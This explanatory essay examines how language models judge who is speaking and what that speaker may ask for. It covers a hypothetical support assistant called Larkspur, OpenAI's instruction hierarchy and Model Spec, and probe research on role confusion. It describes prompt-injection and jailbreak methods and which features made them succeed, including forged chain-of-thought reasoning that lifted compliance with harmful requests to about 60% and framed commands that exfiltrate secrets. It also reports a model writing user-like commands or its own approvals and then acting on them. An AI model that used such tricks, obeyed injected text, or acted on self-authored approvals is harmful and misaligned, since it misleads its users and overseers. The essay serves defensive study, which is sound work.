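# Knowledge as a Credential: How Language Models Infer Authority from Context

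## What does it mean to treat knowledge as a credential?

To treat knowledge as a credential is to give someone more trust or access because of what they appear to know. A credential is something a person presents to show who they are or what they may do, such as a passport, a staff badge or a password. People also accept looser evidence. A caller who knows the manager's nickname and the date of the office move sounds like a colleague, and many receptionists will treat the caller as one. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have only text from which to judge who is speaking and what that speaker may ask for.

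In a hypothetical case, an internet provider runs a support assistant on its public website. The assistant is a language model that follows a page of instructions from the provider. Inside the company, the project is called Larkspur. A user complains that Larkspur has been cutting its answers short since the last change, quotes two sentences of its instructions word for word, and asks for the current table of retention discounts, the price cuts that staff may offer to customers who threaten to leave. The instructions reserve that table for staff. The user has not claimed to work for the provider, and nothing in the message is false.

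Whether the assistant should hand over the table depends on who is speaking, which channel the text came through, and what that speaker is allowed to have. The provider's software can determine for certain that the message came through the public chat window. The speaker is harder to identify, and could be an engineer on the project, a contractor who left last year, or a customer with a forwarded screenshot.

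Authentication means establishing which person or system a message comes from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes rules for doing this online. Under the definition in NIST's *Glossary*, a person authenticates by proving possession and control of something already bound to their account, and until then is only a "claimant". (NIST also uses "credential" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, for the record that ties an identity to such a proof.) The Larkspur user is not even a claimant, because they have named no account and offered nothing that the provider ever registered.

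Authorization is a separate step, in which the provider's rules determine what an identified party is allowed to do. A network engineer who has proved their identity might still not be allowed to see the discount table, while a stranger can be told the opening hours. A model that shares the table because someone sounds like staff has neither verified their identity nor checked their authorization.

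A principal is a party whose instructions a system is meant to act on. The assistant has two, the provider and the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the maker of ChatGPT sets out how its models should behave, names these two the developer and the user and puts the developer higher. It also concedes something awkward: in an application that another company has built on OpenAI's models, the assistant cannot know whether any user exists apart from the developer. A developer trying out a new product types into the same box as a customer would. So the Larkspur message could, for all the model can tell, come from the people who wrote its instructions. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a revision of the document in August 2026 and mention no change to the roles.)

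The last basic term is provenance, which means where text came from, even if the text names a different source. Provenance can differ from the channel through which the text arrived. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary for colleagues. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for sensitive numbers and forward them to an outside address. The whole message arrived through the user's channel, but the request probably came from a stranger's web page. OpenAI wants the assistant to check with the user before acting on the request.

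### Secrets and obscure facts

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sort proofs of identity into three kinds: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a device that holds a cryptographic key; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. Two proofs of the same kind count as one, so adding a PIN to a password does not add a second factor. The Larkspur user offered a name and a quotation. Both are something you know, and a single leaked document could have contained them.

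The NIST guidelines also require a password to be secret, meaning that an attacker could not practically guess it or find it out some other way. Entropy is the standard measure of how hard a value is to guess. A value with n bits of entropy is as uncertain as a random string of n binary digits, which has 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, guidance to an earlier edition of the rules, puts a typical cryptographic key at 112 bits or more, roughly 5 × 10³³ possibilities, and permits one-time codes from a printed list to have as few as 20 bits, about a million possibilities. If the provider names its projects after garden flowers and an outsider could list a thousand of them, the name Larkspur has about 10 bits of entropy.

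A bigger worry than guessing is that the wrong person may already know the fact. A fact can be obscure without anyone having agreed to protect it. Project names, for example, exist so that colleagues can talk about their work, and they spread into calendars, slides and job advertisements. The quoted instructions are hardly safer, because the model reads them at the start of every conversation and can repeat them in an answer. NIST calls the answers to security questions "private but not secret", a description that also fits project names and instructions. Security questions are the familiar form of knowledge-based authentication, which checks identity by asking for facts that only the right person is supposed to know. NIST no longer accepts this method as a way to log in.

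Passwords also leak. NIST notes that an attacker can guess a password, watch someone type it, find it written down, or install software that records keystrokes. But a password belongs to one account, and its owner can change it if it leaks. Nobody can change the name Larkspur without renaming the project. Even if every employee kept the name secret, knowing it would show only that the speaker is one of several hundred people, not which one, and the engineer and the sales agent may have different rights.

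In one respect, the Larkspur message is weaker evidence than the answer to a security question, because the user chose what to show instead of answering a question someone else chose, as a customer does when a bank asks for their first school. Someone who has only three pieces of inside information will mention those three, and the listener won't find out how much that person doesn't know.

### How a conversation reaches the model

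A language model works by continuing a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it on a huge body of text and then, for use as a chatbot, on text laid out as conversations. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software for running them, explains in *Chat templates* that a chat is still one sequence of tokens to the model.

The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role that labels the text's source. A template then joins the messages into a single sequence and inserts special tokens, which are reserved markers that show where a message begins or ends and whose turn it is. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. If the application omits this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

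These markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Hugging Face compares two chat models built from the same base. One brackets each user message with an opening and a closing marker, and the other puts a separate marker before each speaker's turn. Either model performs drastically worse when given the wrong markers.

In the Larkspur conversation, the model receives roughly this sequence: a marker for the system's turn, the provider's page of instructions, a marker for the user's turn, the complaint and the request, and a marker for its own reply. The page of instructions is the system prompt, which a developer or operator places before the conversation and users usually do not see. (OpenAI reserves the system role for its own messages and puts the provider's instructions in the developer role.) The sequence contains no login record or staff badge. The provider's software may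 have recorded that this visitor signed in as an employee, but the model receives that information only if the software includes it in the text or another input.

In OpenAI's scheme, a role label records where the application put a piece of text, but even a correct label may not identify who wrote it. The application sets the role, not the model, so a user who types the word "system" does not change the message's label. OpenAI describes the user role as the place for input from end users and also as a catch-all for other data the application wants to supply. Developers can also send messages under the assistant role that the model never wrote.

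A further role, the tool role, applies when a model can use tools. A tool is a program the model can call, for instance to fetch a web page or run code. The tool's output comes back as a new message under that role, and the model continues from the longer sequence, calling more tools if it needs them. An agent is a model that works in this loop and acts with some independence, for example by reading mail, editing files or making purchases. Developers rank the roles by authority, with tool output lowest. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe tool output as content that a model should take into account but never obey.

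A prompt injection is text from a low-authority source that a model follows as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter whose system asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This is an indirect injection because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system, only to a document that the system would read.

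David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix the cause of SQL injection by passing input to the database in a form that it will never execute. A language model has no such separation, because instructions and data both enter as tokens and both affect its prediction of the next token. David C therefore doubts that developers will ever remove prompt injection completely, and prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with its own privileges that a less privileged party can trick into using them.

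The Larkspur message poses a different problem. A user wrote it in the user's own channel, and no part of it is presented as the provider's instructions or a tool's output. The model can read every label correctly and still misjudge the person. The two problems occur together when a user's message contains text made to look like the developer's, or when a web page contains text made to look like the user's.

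### Four cues

Four features of a message can suggest authority, and they tend to occur together. The Larkspur message has two of them, an insider detail and a channel. The other two rows of the table give small, hypothetical additions to it.

| Cue | In the Larkspur case | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit claim of rank | The user adds that they manage the support team | Anyone who can type |
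| Manner of writing | The complaint reads like an engineer's bug report, clipped and full of version numbers | Anyone who can imitate the style |
| Insider detail | The name Larkspur and the two quoted sentences | Anyone who has found them out |
| Channel | The message sits under the user label | The application |

An insider detail is a fact, name or term that normally only a system's developers or staff know. It suggests authority indirectly, because a user who mentions Larkspur makes no claim of rank that someone could check and find false, and leaves the listener to draw the conclusion. A user's manner of writing also suggests authority indirectly. Real engineers both use internal names and write like engineers, so an experiment has to change one cue and hold the others constant to show which one influenced a model. Ye and colleagues do this for style, plain statements about a text's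 source and role labels, but not for insider details, so their results can't be applied directly to Larkspur.

Training gives a model little reason to rely only on the channel, even though the channel is the only one of the four cues that an outsider does not control. In its first training, a model predicts the next word of a play, a forum thread or an email chain better if it can guess who is speaking, and names, tone and shared references all help it guess. Ye and colleagues recount that before chat models had special tokens, people typed a speaker's name and a colon before each line, and models inferred that a reply should follow. Later training on conversations does not separate the cues either, because text under the user label in ordinary chat data also reads like a user's text. A model that relies on style therefore does about as well as one that relies on the label. The two approaches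 give different results only when someone makes style and label conflict, and in the models that Ye and colleagues examined, style then often outweighed the label.

Developers also want models to use context. OpenAI tells its assistant to consider contextual cues and background knowledge as well as the literal wording of a request, because a model that ignored them would be a poor helper. If someone complains about Larkspur in an engineer's vocabulary, the model should probably answer as it would answer an engineer. The same inference becomes a security problem when the model uses it to decide what the person is allowed to have.

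A made-up example shows how much the two uses differ. Suppose the public assistant receives a million messages, of which 1,000 come from staff. Half of the staff messages mention Larkspur, or 500 in total. One in a thousand of the other 999,000 messages also mentions it, or 999 in total. A message that mentions Larkspur therefore has about a one in three chance of coming from staff, compared with one in a thousand for messages in general. That is strong evidence by most standards, and good enough for choosing the tone of a reply. But if the assistant released the discount table on that evidence, it would give the table to an outsider two times out of three. The real share of outsiders would probably be higher, since employees who need the table can look it up internally and have little reason to ask for it in the public chat window.

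## How much authority is each speaker meant to have?

Before any conversation starts, developers try to settle how much authority each speaker should have. They rank the sources of text a model can receive and train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. This ranking is called a principal hierarchy. In the Larkspur case, it puts the provider's instructions above the user's request, however well informed the user seems.

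Chat models had separate labels for the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool output before they had a firm order of priority among them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) traces several kinds of attack to the lack of such an order. In one example, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message. The message contains a meeting proposal followed by an instruction to forward the entire inbox to an outside address, and the assistant obeys. The application had correctly labeled the email as tool output, but the model gave the sender's words as much weight as the user's.

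### Privileges borrowed from operating systems

An operating system keeps its core, the kernel, apart from ordinary programs. Code that runs in kernel mode can reach all of the machine's memory and files, while other programs have to ask for access. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, compared the language models of the time to a computer on which every program runs in kernel mode, so that a stranger's web page has the same power as the developer's own instructions. Operating systems dealt with this problem decades ago by giving programs different levels of privilege. The team proposed the same for text, with the system message at the top, then the user's messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs at the bottom. (By "system message" they meant the application developer's instructions, which OpenAI now puts in the developer role.)

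The comparison is limited because a processor blocks an ordinary program from running a kernel instruction whatever the program contains, and a language model has no such mechanism. The team therefore had to teach the model the order by example, which gives it a tendency to follow the order, but the right input may still overcome that tendency.

The model should still follow a low-ranked instruction that fits the purpose of the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a developer sets up a car sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. Misaligned instructions include an attempt to turn the sales assistant into a gardening helper and a question about the equations of fluid flow, which doesn't conflict with the developer's instructions but has nothing to do with selling cars. The model should ignore misaligned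 instructions where it can, and refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

The team needed training examples of both kinds. For aligned instructions, they had a model write compound requests and split them into pieces. For example, a request for a twenty-line poem in Spanish became "write a poem," "use Spanish," and "use twenty lines." They placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message.

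For misaligned instructions, they instead trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. A model wrote a system message containing a rule, such as never giving legal advice, and then user messages designed to trick an assistant into breaking it. In some examples, the training target was an answer that followed the rule. The team found these answers by sampling repeatedly and having another model check the results. If the trick left nothing sensible to answer, the target was a refusal.

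Web pages needed a different method. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train a second model to plant instructions in search results that would confuse the first model. They then trained the first model to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. They assumed that the model should never follow instructions on a web page or in a tool's output, an assumption OpenAI has since loosened.

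Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's chat models, on the hierarchy examples and compared it with a copy that had the same further training without them. Robustness rose on every main test, by up to 63%. It also rose by up to 34% on types of attack kept out of the training data, including attempts to extract a password from the system message and injections through tools other than the browser. Scores on general ability stayed about the same. Describing the hierarchy in the system message instead of training the model on it worked far less well.

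One of their examples involves a false credential. The system message contained a password and an order never to reveal it. A user's message imitated a system note, announced an exception to the usual rules and mentioned an authorized user. The comparison model revealed the password, and the trained model declined. This is a single case selected as an illustration, but a hierarchy ought to defeat this kind of claim because the announcement arrived under the user's label.

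It is less certain that the model had learned to go by the label. The trained model did worse than the comparison model on two sets of harmless messages: ordinary questions about its system message, and messages that looked like jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training) but asked for nothing wrong. The second result suggests that the model had partly learned what an attack looks like. In the training data, text that deserved to be ignored usually came from a low-ranked source and read like a trick, so the model could have learned to rely on either feature, and the Larkspur message does not read like a trick.

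The team also trained the model to refuse requests to repeat its system message but to answer basic questions, such as whether it had a browser. One reason they give is that knowing the message can help with other attacks. Someone who can quote two sentences of it, as the Larkspur user does, may therefore be a colleague or an attacker who has completed the first step.

### Six levels

OpenAI (2025) set out a finer ranking in the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, with five levels of authority and a category for text with none.

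| Level | Where the instructions come from | What prevails over them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The *Model Spec* alone | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | The *Model Spec*, and system messages, which only OpenAI can send | Root rules |
| Developer | Developer messages, and some defaults in the *Model Spec* | Root and system rules |
| User | User messages, and some defaults in the *Model Spec* | Root, system and developer instructions |
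| Guideline | The *Model Spec* alone | Any of the above, and also hints from context |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages, quoted text, images and other untrusted material | Not applicable: the model ignores instructions here unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

Root rules are mostly prohibitions on contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law and trying to undermine the ranking itself. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Until September 2025, the top level was called Platform and had the same authority as the system level. OpenAI then renamed it and moved it above the system level, so the company's own system messages can no longer override these rules.

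The system level lets OpenAI vary the rules by product or by user characteristics such as age. A fact about the user can therefore change what the model does without the model relying on the user's own claim, because OpenAI supplies the rule through a channel the user cannot write to.

Developers come next, and OpenAI gives them wide latitude because it expects customers to leave an application that restricts them too much. Users can direct whatever the developer has left open. Guidelines, which mostly cover tone and style, rank lowest and can be overridden implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

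OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company did not train its models to judge for themselves which instructions deserve to be followed. The models would be applying OpenAI's view of what is good for society, which would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. A second reason, which bears more directly on identity, is that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. Fixed rules make up for some of that missing knowledge.

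### How the model is supposed to choose

Under the *Model Spec*, the model first collects candidate instructions. These are all the instructions in the document itself, plus everything phrased as an instruction in the plain, unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each candidate has the authority of the section or message that contains it.

The model next discards an instruction if it conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-ranked one, if a later message at the same level has replaced it, or if the model suspects it is a mistake. The model should follow all the remaining instructions, and say so openly if there are some it can't follow.

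In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a model as a mathematics tutor for a ninth-grade student and tells it to give hints, never the full solution. The student demands the full solution. The developer's instruction has more authority than the student's, so the model sets the demand aside and offers a first step. In another example, a user asks a recipe assistant for sports news. No stated rule forbids the topic, but the request goes against the evident purpose of the application, so the model steers the conversation back to cooking.

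This procedure assigns authority to messages, so a person has only as much authority as the channel they are using. In another company's application, the model cannot tell whether the user and the developer are different people, or how the messages it receives relate to what the user sees or does. OpenAI therefore has the model treat user and developer messages alike until a conversation contains both, and then give the developer's messages priority, which it can do without knowing whether one person wrote them all.

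An engineer who wrote the Larkspur instructions therefore has only a user's authority when typing into the public chat window. This does the engineer little harm, though it sounds unfair, because anyone who can edit the provider's instructions can change the rule there. People without that access should not be changing the rule through the chat window.

### A testing mode and a pasted request

In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message tells the model that it is in "safety testing mode" and should ignore all safety policies. The user then asks for a sexual story about a minor. The system message ranks above developers and users, but a root rule forbids the content, so the model disregards that instruction and declines the request.

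The model does not need to work out whether the announcement is genuine, because the answer would be the same even if it came from OpenAI's own testers. OpenAI grants that models without such limits are useful for safety testing, but it does not want a system message to be able to unlock the models it releases to the public. A tester with a legitimate need for an unrestricted model has to use a different one. Since no message can override the rule, there is no advantage in pretending to be a tester.

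The pasted productivity article, which contains a stray request to search the user's email and forward sensitive numbers, is a harder case for the procedure. Because the user pasted the article without quotation marks, the request is plain text in a user message, and a literal reading makes it a candidate with user authority. Users are also entitled to have their own email searched, so the ranking alone does not clearly rule out the request.

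A separate rule about doubtful instructions prevents this. The model should take special care if an instruction seems out of line with what the user otherwise wants, or if it's unclear where the instruction came from, and should ask before doing anything that could have bad consequences. In OpenAI's preferred answer, the model drafts the summary, points out the odd line, and asks whether the user meant it or whether it came from the web page. The user, who has the authority to decide, can then adopt or disown the request.

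Under this rule, a model has good reason to pause when context suggests that a piece of text came from someone less trusted than its label indicates. It is not supposed to give the text more authority when context suggests that the source is more trusted. Evidence of low standing is more reliable because attackers have reason to fake only high standing. Wrongly raising a stranger's authority can also do more harm than pausing needlessly, since the model may send out data that nobody can retrieve, while a needless question wastes a few seconds.

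### What context may change

OpenAI nevertheless wants its models to read every instruction in context, including the user's history. It also wants them not to let lower-ranked text influence how they interpret higher-ranked principles, whether that text is a command, a moral appeal, a clever argument or an invitation to play a different character. A remark about Larkspur in an engineer's vocabulary is both a contextual cue and lower-ranked text, so both rules apply.

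The authority levels answer part of this question. Context can override a guideline, so a user who writes like an engineer can get a terse, technical reply without asking for one. Only an explicit instruction can override user-level defaults, which include truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI does not want these defaults to "quietly drift based on vibes". Users cannot override developer rules, even with an explicit instruction.

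Sometimes a model can avoid guessing who is speaking. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user with no stated age asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The user could be a parent with a child listening, or an adult trying out the model. OpenAI prefers a reply that some people believe in the tooth fairy and that the surprise in the morning is what matters, which suits either user. The Larkspur assistant could similarly take the complaint about shortened answers seriously, and add that staff can find the discount table on the company's internal system.

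The ranking determines which of two conflicting instructions prevails, but when the user requests the table itself, the model has to know who is typing before it can tell whether there is a conflict. The provider's rule, at developer level, reserves the table for staff, and the request is at user level. If the user is a customer, the request conflicts with the rule, and the rule prevails. If the user works in the relevant team, the rule permits the request.

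So a model can respect every level, without treating the user's message as the provider's, and still give the table to an outsider if it infers that the user is staff. The project name, the quotations and the style of the complaint all encourage that inference. OpenAI's ban on lower-ranked influence gives little help, because the user has supplied evidence on a question that the rule left open, rather than argued about what the rule means. A provider could settle that question by forbidding the assistant to share the table with anyone in the public chat. As with the testing mode, it would then not matter who was asking.

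OpenAI's rules for agents contain a similar gap. An agent should work within an agreed scope, which sets out what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. Only the "original user or developer" may widen that scope. This rule is easy to apply in a short exchange in a single window. But an agent that takes messages from several people over several weeks has to establish that the person asking for a wider scope is the one who set the limits, and it cannot determine this from the rank of the message.

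### Borrowed authority

Text with no authority of its own can gain some by delegation. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has edited the page to add instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user did delegate authority to the page, so an assistant that applied the ranking mechanically would follow all the instructions. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that no sensible IT department would order such steps, and to check with the user before acting.

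In October 2025 OpenAI went further and allowed that a relevant tool output may sometimes carry implicit authority, if following it fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. In the training data of 2024, models were meant to ignore every instruction from a tool. The change was probably unavoidable once models began to work as agents. If a user asks an agent to install a program, and the program's manual lists a step to complete first, the agent has to follow the manual to do the job.

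The drawback is that the model must again judge from context whether the manual's step is part of what the user wanted, and an attacker will try to make a planted instruction look like such a step. If the user delegates authority to the manual, that authority can't exceed the user's own. This limits the damage, but an agent with access to the user's email and bank account can still do a lot of harm within those limits.

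### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec with a new edition on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions must understand people's intentions in situations their instructions do not address. The new edition groups its guidance under five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and keeps the order of authority. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that order as OpenAI setting the boundaries, developers directing their applications within them, and users directing the model's work subject to both.

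Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts line by line and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the document itself still the only source of root rules. However, the duty to control and disclose side effects, such as deleted files or sent emails, moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Under a related rule that stayed at root level, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

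The larger addition is a subsection on context. Under this subsection, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the model must distinguish what a user has stated from what it has inferred. Preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. OpenAI has now stated explicitly that an inference ranks below a statement, which readers had to work out for themselves from the earlier edition.

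This only partly settles the Larkspur case, because the rule covers preferences, such as a liking for short answers, and whether the user works for the provider is not a preference. In one of the new examples, which is closer to the case, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. A fraudster who knows the supplier's name and the usual amount can produce a convincing bill, so the agent should not treat a correct name and amount as proof that the new account belongs to the supplier. The agent asks because the account has changed, which it can check however familiar the rest of the bill looks.

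Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The older example of the pasted article has the same weakness, because the stray line would send the user's data to an outside address that contains the word "attacker". A real attacker would use an address that looked like a colleague's, and might ask for something a colleague would plausibly want.

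Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish documents like OpenAI's *Model Spec*, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on rules in its counterpart, Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks that the October revision widened the difference.

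A looser hierarchy helps in cases nobody foresaw, because a model can weigh a good reason from a low-ranked source instead of discarding it. But it also relies more on the model's impression of who is speaking and why. If that impression rests on a project name and a confident manner, an impostor can exploit the extra discretion. A strict ranking has the same weakness wherever a rule depends on who the user is, as the discount table shows, so the two approaches differ in degree.

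### How closely models keep to the ranking

OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. Some of the shortfall is deliberate, because the company usually writes the document to describe behavior up to three months ahead. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible, and charted how well successive models complied with each section. OpenAI interprets the results as real and broad improvement over time, though it says a small part of the apparent gain comes from judging older models by newer rules.

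That is evidence of a trend, from the company that wrote both the rules and the test. It is weaker evidence about whether the model can resist impostors. A few representative examples can show that a model usually ranks a developer's instruction above a user's, but an impostor can keep trying different approaches until one works. A test of resistance would have to hold the request fixed and vary the signs of authority around it, and a broad test suite has little room for that.

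OpenAI gives several reasons why models fall short. Training may lag behind a revision of the rules or accidentally teach something that contradicts them, and it can never cover every situation that arises in use. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons its developers did not intend, then behave differently when circumstances change. This last problem is especially likely with a hierarchy, because style and label rarely conflict in training, and Ye and colleagues found that models often follow style when they do.

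## How does a model work out who wrote a piece of text?

A ranking of sources helps only if the model can tell which source a piece of text came from. A model that relies on cues other than the label can internally treat text as coming from a source other than the labeled one, an error that Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

Behavior alone does not reveal this error. An agent that obeys a command hidden in a web page may have mistaken the command for the user's, or it may have recognized that the command came from the page and obeyed anyway. More training on which instructions take priority might correct the second fault but would do little for the first. Ye and colleagues therefore took measurements inside the model before it wrote a reply.

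### How a role probe works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. It updates this list layer by layer based on the surrounding text, so the word "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Anyone with access to these numbers can train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to read a particular fact from them without changing the language model.

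A role probe estimates which role the model assigns to a token. For a hidden state h, it gives each role r a score by multiplying every number in h by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant:

s_r = w_r · h + b_r

It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(r | h) = exp(s_r) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Here the sum runs over all the roles. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the correct role tends to get a high probability.

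To train a probe, Ye and colleagues started with 250 passages of web text that belonged to no role, each 1,024 tokens long. They made five copies of each passage and labeled one as a system message, one as a user message, one as the assistant's answer, one as tool output and one as the model's reasoning. (Many recent models write out private working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and the template gives it a separate label.) Because the copies have identical words, any consistent difference between their hidden states must come from the label. Ordinary conversations would be poor training material because label and style go together in them, so a probe could succeed by detecting questions instead of the effect of the label.

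The team also controlled for position. Many templates put the answer after the reasoning, so the assistant copies would come later in the sequence and the probe could identify them by position. To prevent this, the team put random filler where the reasoning would be, added matching filler before the other copies, and excluded all the filler from the training data. They also excluded the label tokens, so the probe had to rely on the ordinary words.

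A token's Userness is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role, and its CoTness is the probability that it assigns to the model's own reasoning. A Userness of 88% means that the token's hidden state closely resembles those that a genuine user label produces. Before using a probe, the team checked that it could identify the labels on new web text and on real conversations, which were unlike anything in its training data.

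### One conversation with three sets of labels

The first experiment used a short conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, how to grow tomatoes. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's questions averaged 3% and the model's answers 5%. When the team deleted every label but kept the words, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the entire conversation under a single user label, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

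The second figure is surprising because the probe had learned only the effect of labels, yet it gave almost the same reading without them. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate internal features for "labeled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". The terse, fragmentary style of the reasoning moves the hidden states in the same direction as the label does, and when the two conflict, the style has the larger effect.

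This is a single conversation, and the team notes that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually well, so the contrast may be clearer here than in other models. "Style" is also an imprecise term for what remained after the team deleted the labels, because the reasoning still followed a question, discussed what the user wanted and came before an answer. Any of these could have contributed to the reading.

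A larger test addressed the first of these limits. The team took user messages from 200 real conversations and had each of four open models write its own replies. They then measured the user-style text twice, once under the correct label and once with the whole conversation labeled as tool output, which imitates an indirect prompt injection against an agent.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label | Toolness under the tool label |
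|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong label lowered Userness in every model, but by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the models relied only on the label, the third column would be near zero and the fourth near 100%. The label had even less effect on text in the style of the assistant, which kept 85% to 98% of its Assistantness under the tool label.

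The confusion was less complete in real attacks, where the hidden command is a few lines in a long page. Across 100 attacks on an agent running gpt-oss-20b, commands planted in web pages averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness.

### Rewording a forgery

To test whether behavior follows these readings, Ye and colleagues devised an attack that should fail against any model that can distinguish its own reasoning from text written by someone else. They had a second model write a passage in the style of the target model's reasoning, concluding that a harmful request was permissible, and sent the request and passage together in one user message. Across 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests sent alone and about 60% of those sent with the forged reasoning.

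Forgeries that justified compliance on absurd grounds, such as the user owning a lucky coin, worked about as well as those that cited a plausible policy. A model that read the forgery as a user's argument would presumably have rejected the lucky coin. Ye and colleagues infer that the models read the forgeries as conclusions they had already reached themselves.

The rewording test then separated style from argument by having the second model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its content. The forgeries' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the original forgeries had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, which is possible because an imitation can contain the typical features more densely than the original. After the rewording, the forgeries' average CoTness fell to 29%, and the probe put most of the probability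 on the user role, where the text belonged.

The team also removed one feature at a time. Turning the clipped fragments into full sentences cut success from 61% to 26%. Replacing a two-word phrase that is common in the model's reasoning cut it to 42%, and changing the pronouns cut it only to 58%. The space before a word also mattered. In this model's format, the first word of a reasoning block has no space before it, which makes it a different token from the same word in mid-sentence. Only the version without the space raised CoTness.

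When the team sorted 626 original and reworded forgeries by CoTness, the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest 90%. The request and the argument were the same within each pair, so the change in wording must account for the change in success. It is less clear which aspect of the wording was responsible, because the rewriting "changes a lot of stuff simultaneously", as the paper's first author concedes on the forum LessWrong under the name charlescye.

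### Stating a source in plain words

To study commands hidden in web pages, Ye and colleagues kept one command fixed, an order to send a file of secrets to an outside address, and varied the text around it. Rewording is of little use here, because users have no uniform style that a researcher could remove. The researchers wrote 212 surrounding texts, or frames. Some stated in plain language that the command came from the user or from a tool. Others copied the headers that other companies' models use to mark a speaker's turn, and 30 gave no hint of a source.

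The team measured Userness only over the words of the command, which never changed, so any difference in Userness came from the frame. Frames that named the user as the source made up 24% of all frames but all of the top 5% by Userness. Simply stating, falsely, that the text came from the user moved the hidden states in the same direction as a genuine user label does.

In 1,000 attempts, an agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a Wikipedia page it had fetched, which contained one of the framed commands. The commands succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The team measured Userness before the agent began its response.

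Frames that name the user might be better attacks regardless of their Userness. To check, the team fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success while holding the others fixed. The coefficient on Userness was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. If two frames declare the same source, the one with Userness 10 percentage points higher therefore has about 1.8 times the odds of success (exp(0.601) ≈ 1.8). Small differences in format, such as capital letters and spacing, were enough to produce gaps of this size.

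In an earlier comparison using ordinary hidden commands without forged reasoning, gpt-oss-20b followed the commands 26% of the time and the other models 0% to 2%, so the 70% should not be taken as typical of other models. The team picked a model that fails often enough to show a pattern in its failures.

Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and, in later turns, acts on it as if the user had sent it. An agent that needs a person's approval for a purchase could write the approval itself and then act on it.

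### Position and the system prompt

Position was the misleading cue for system text. Ye and colleagues took the 200 conversations, removed the labels, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly labeled, 100 tokens from the start. The system prompt averaged about 5% Systemness, while unlabeled text at the start came close to 100%. Systemness then fell almost steadily with distance from the start. The probe could not have learned this pattern in training, because position and label were unrelated there.

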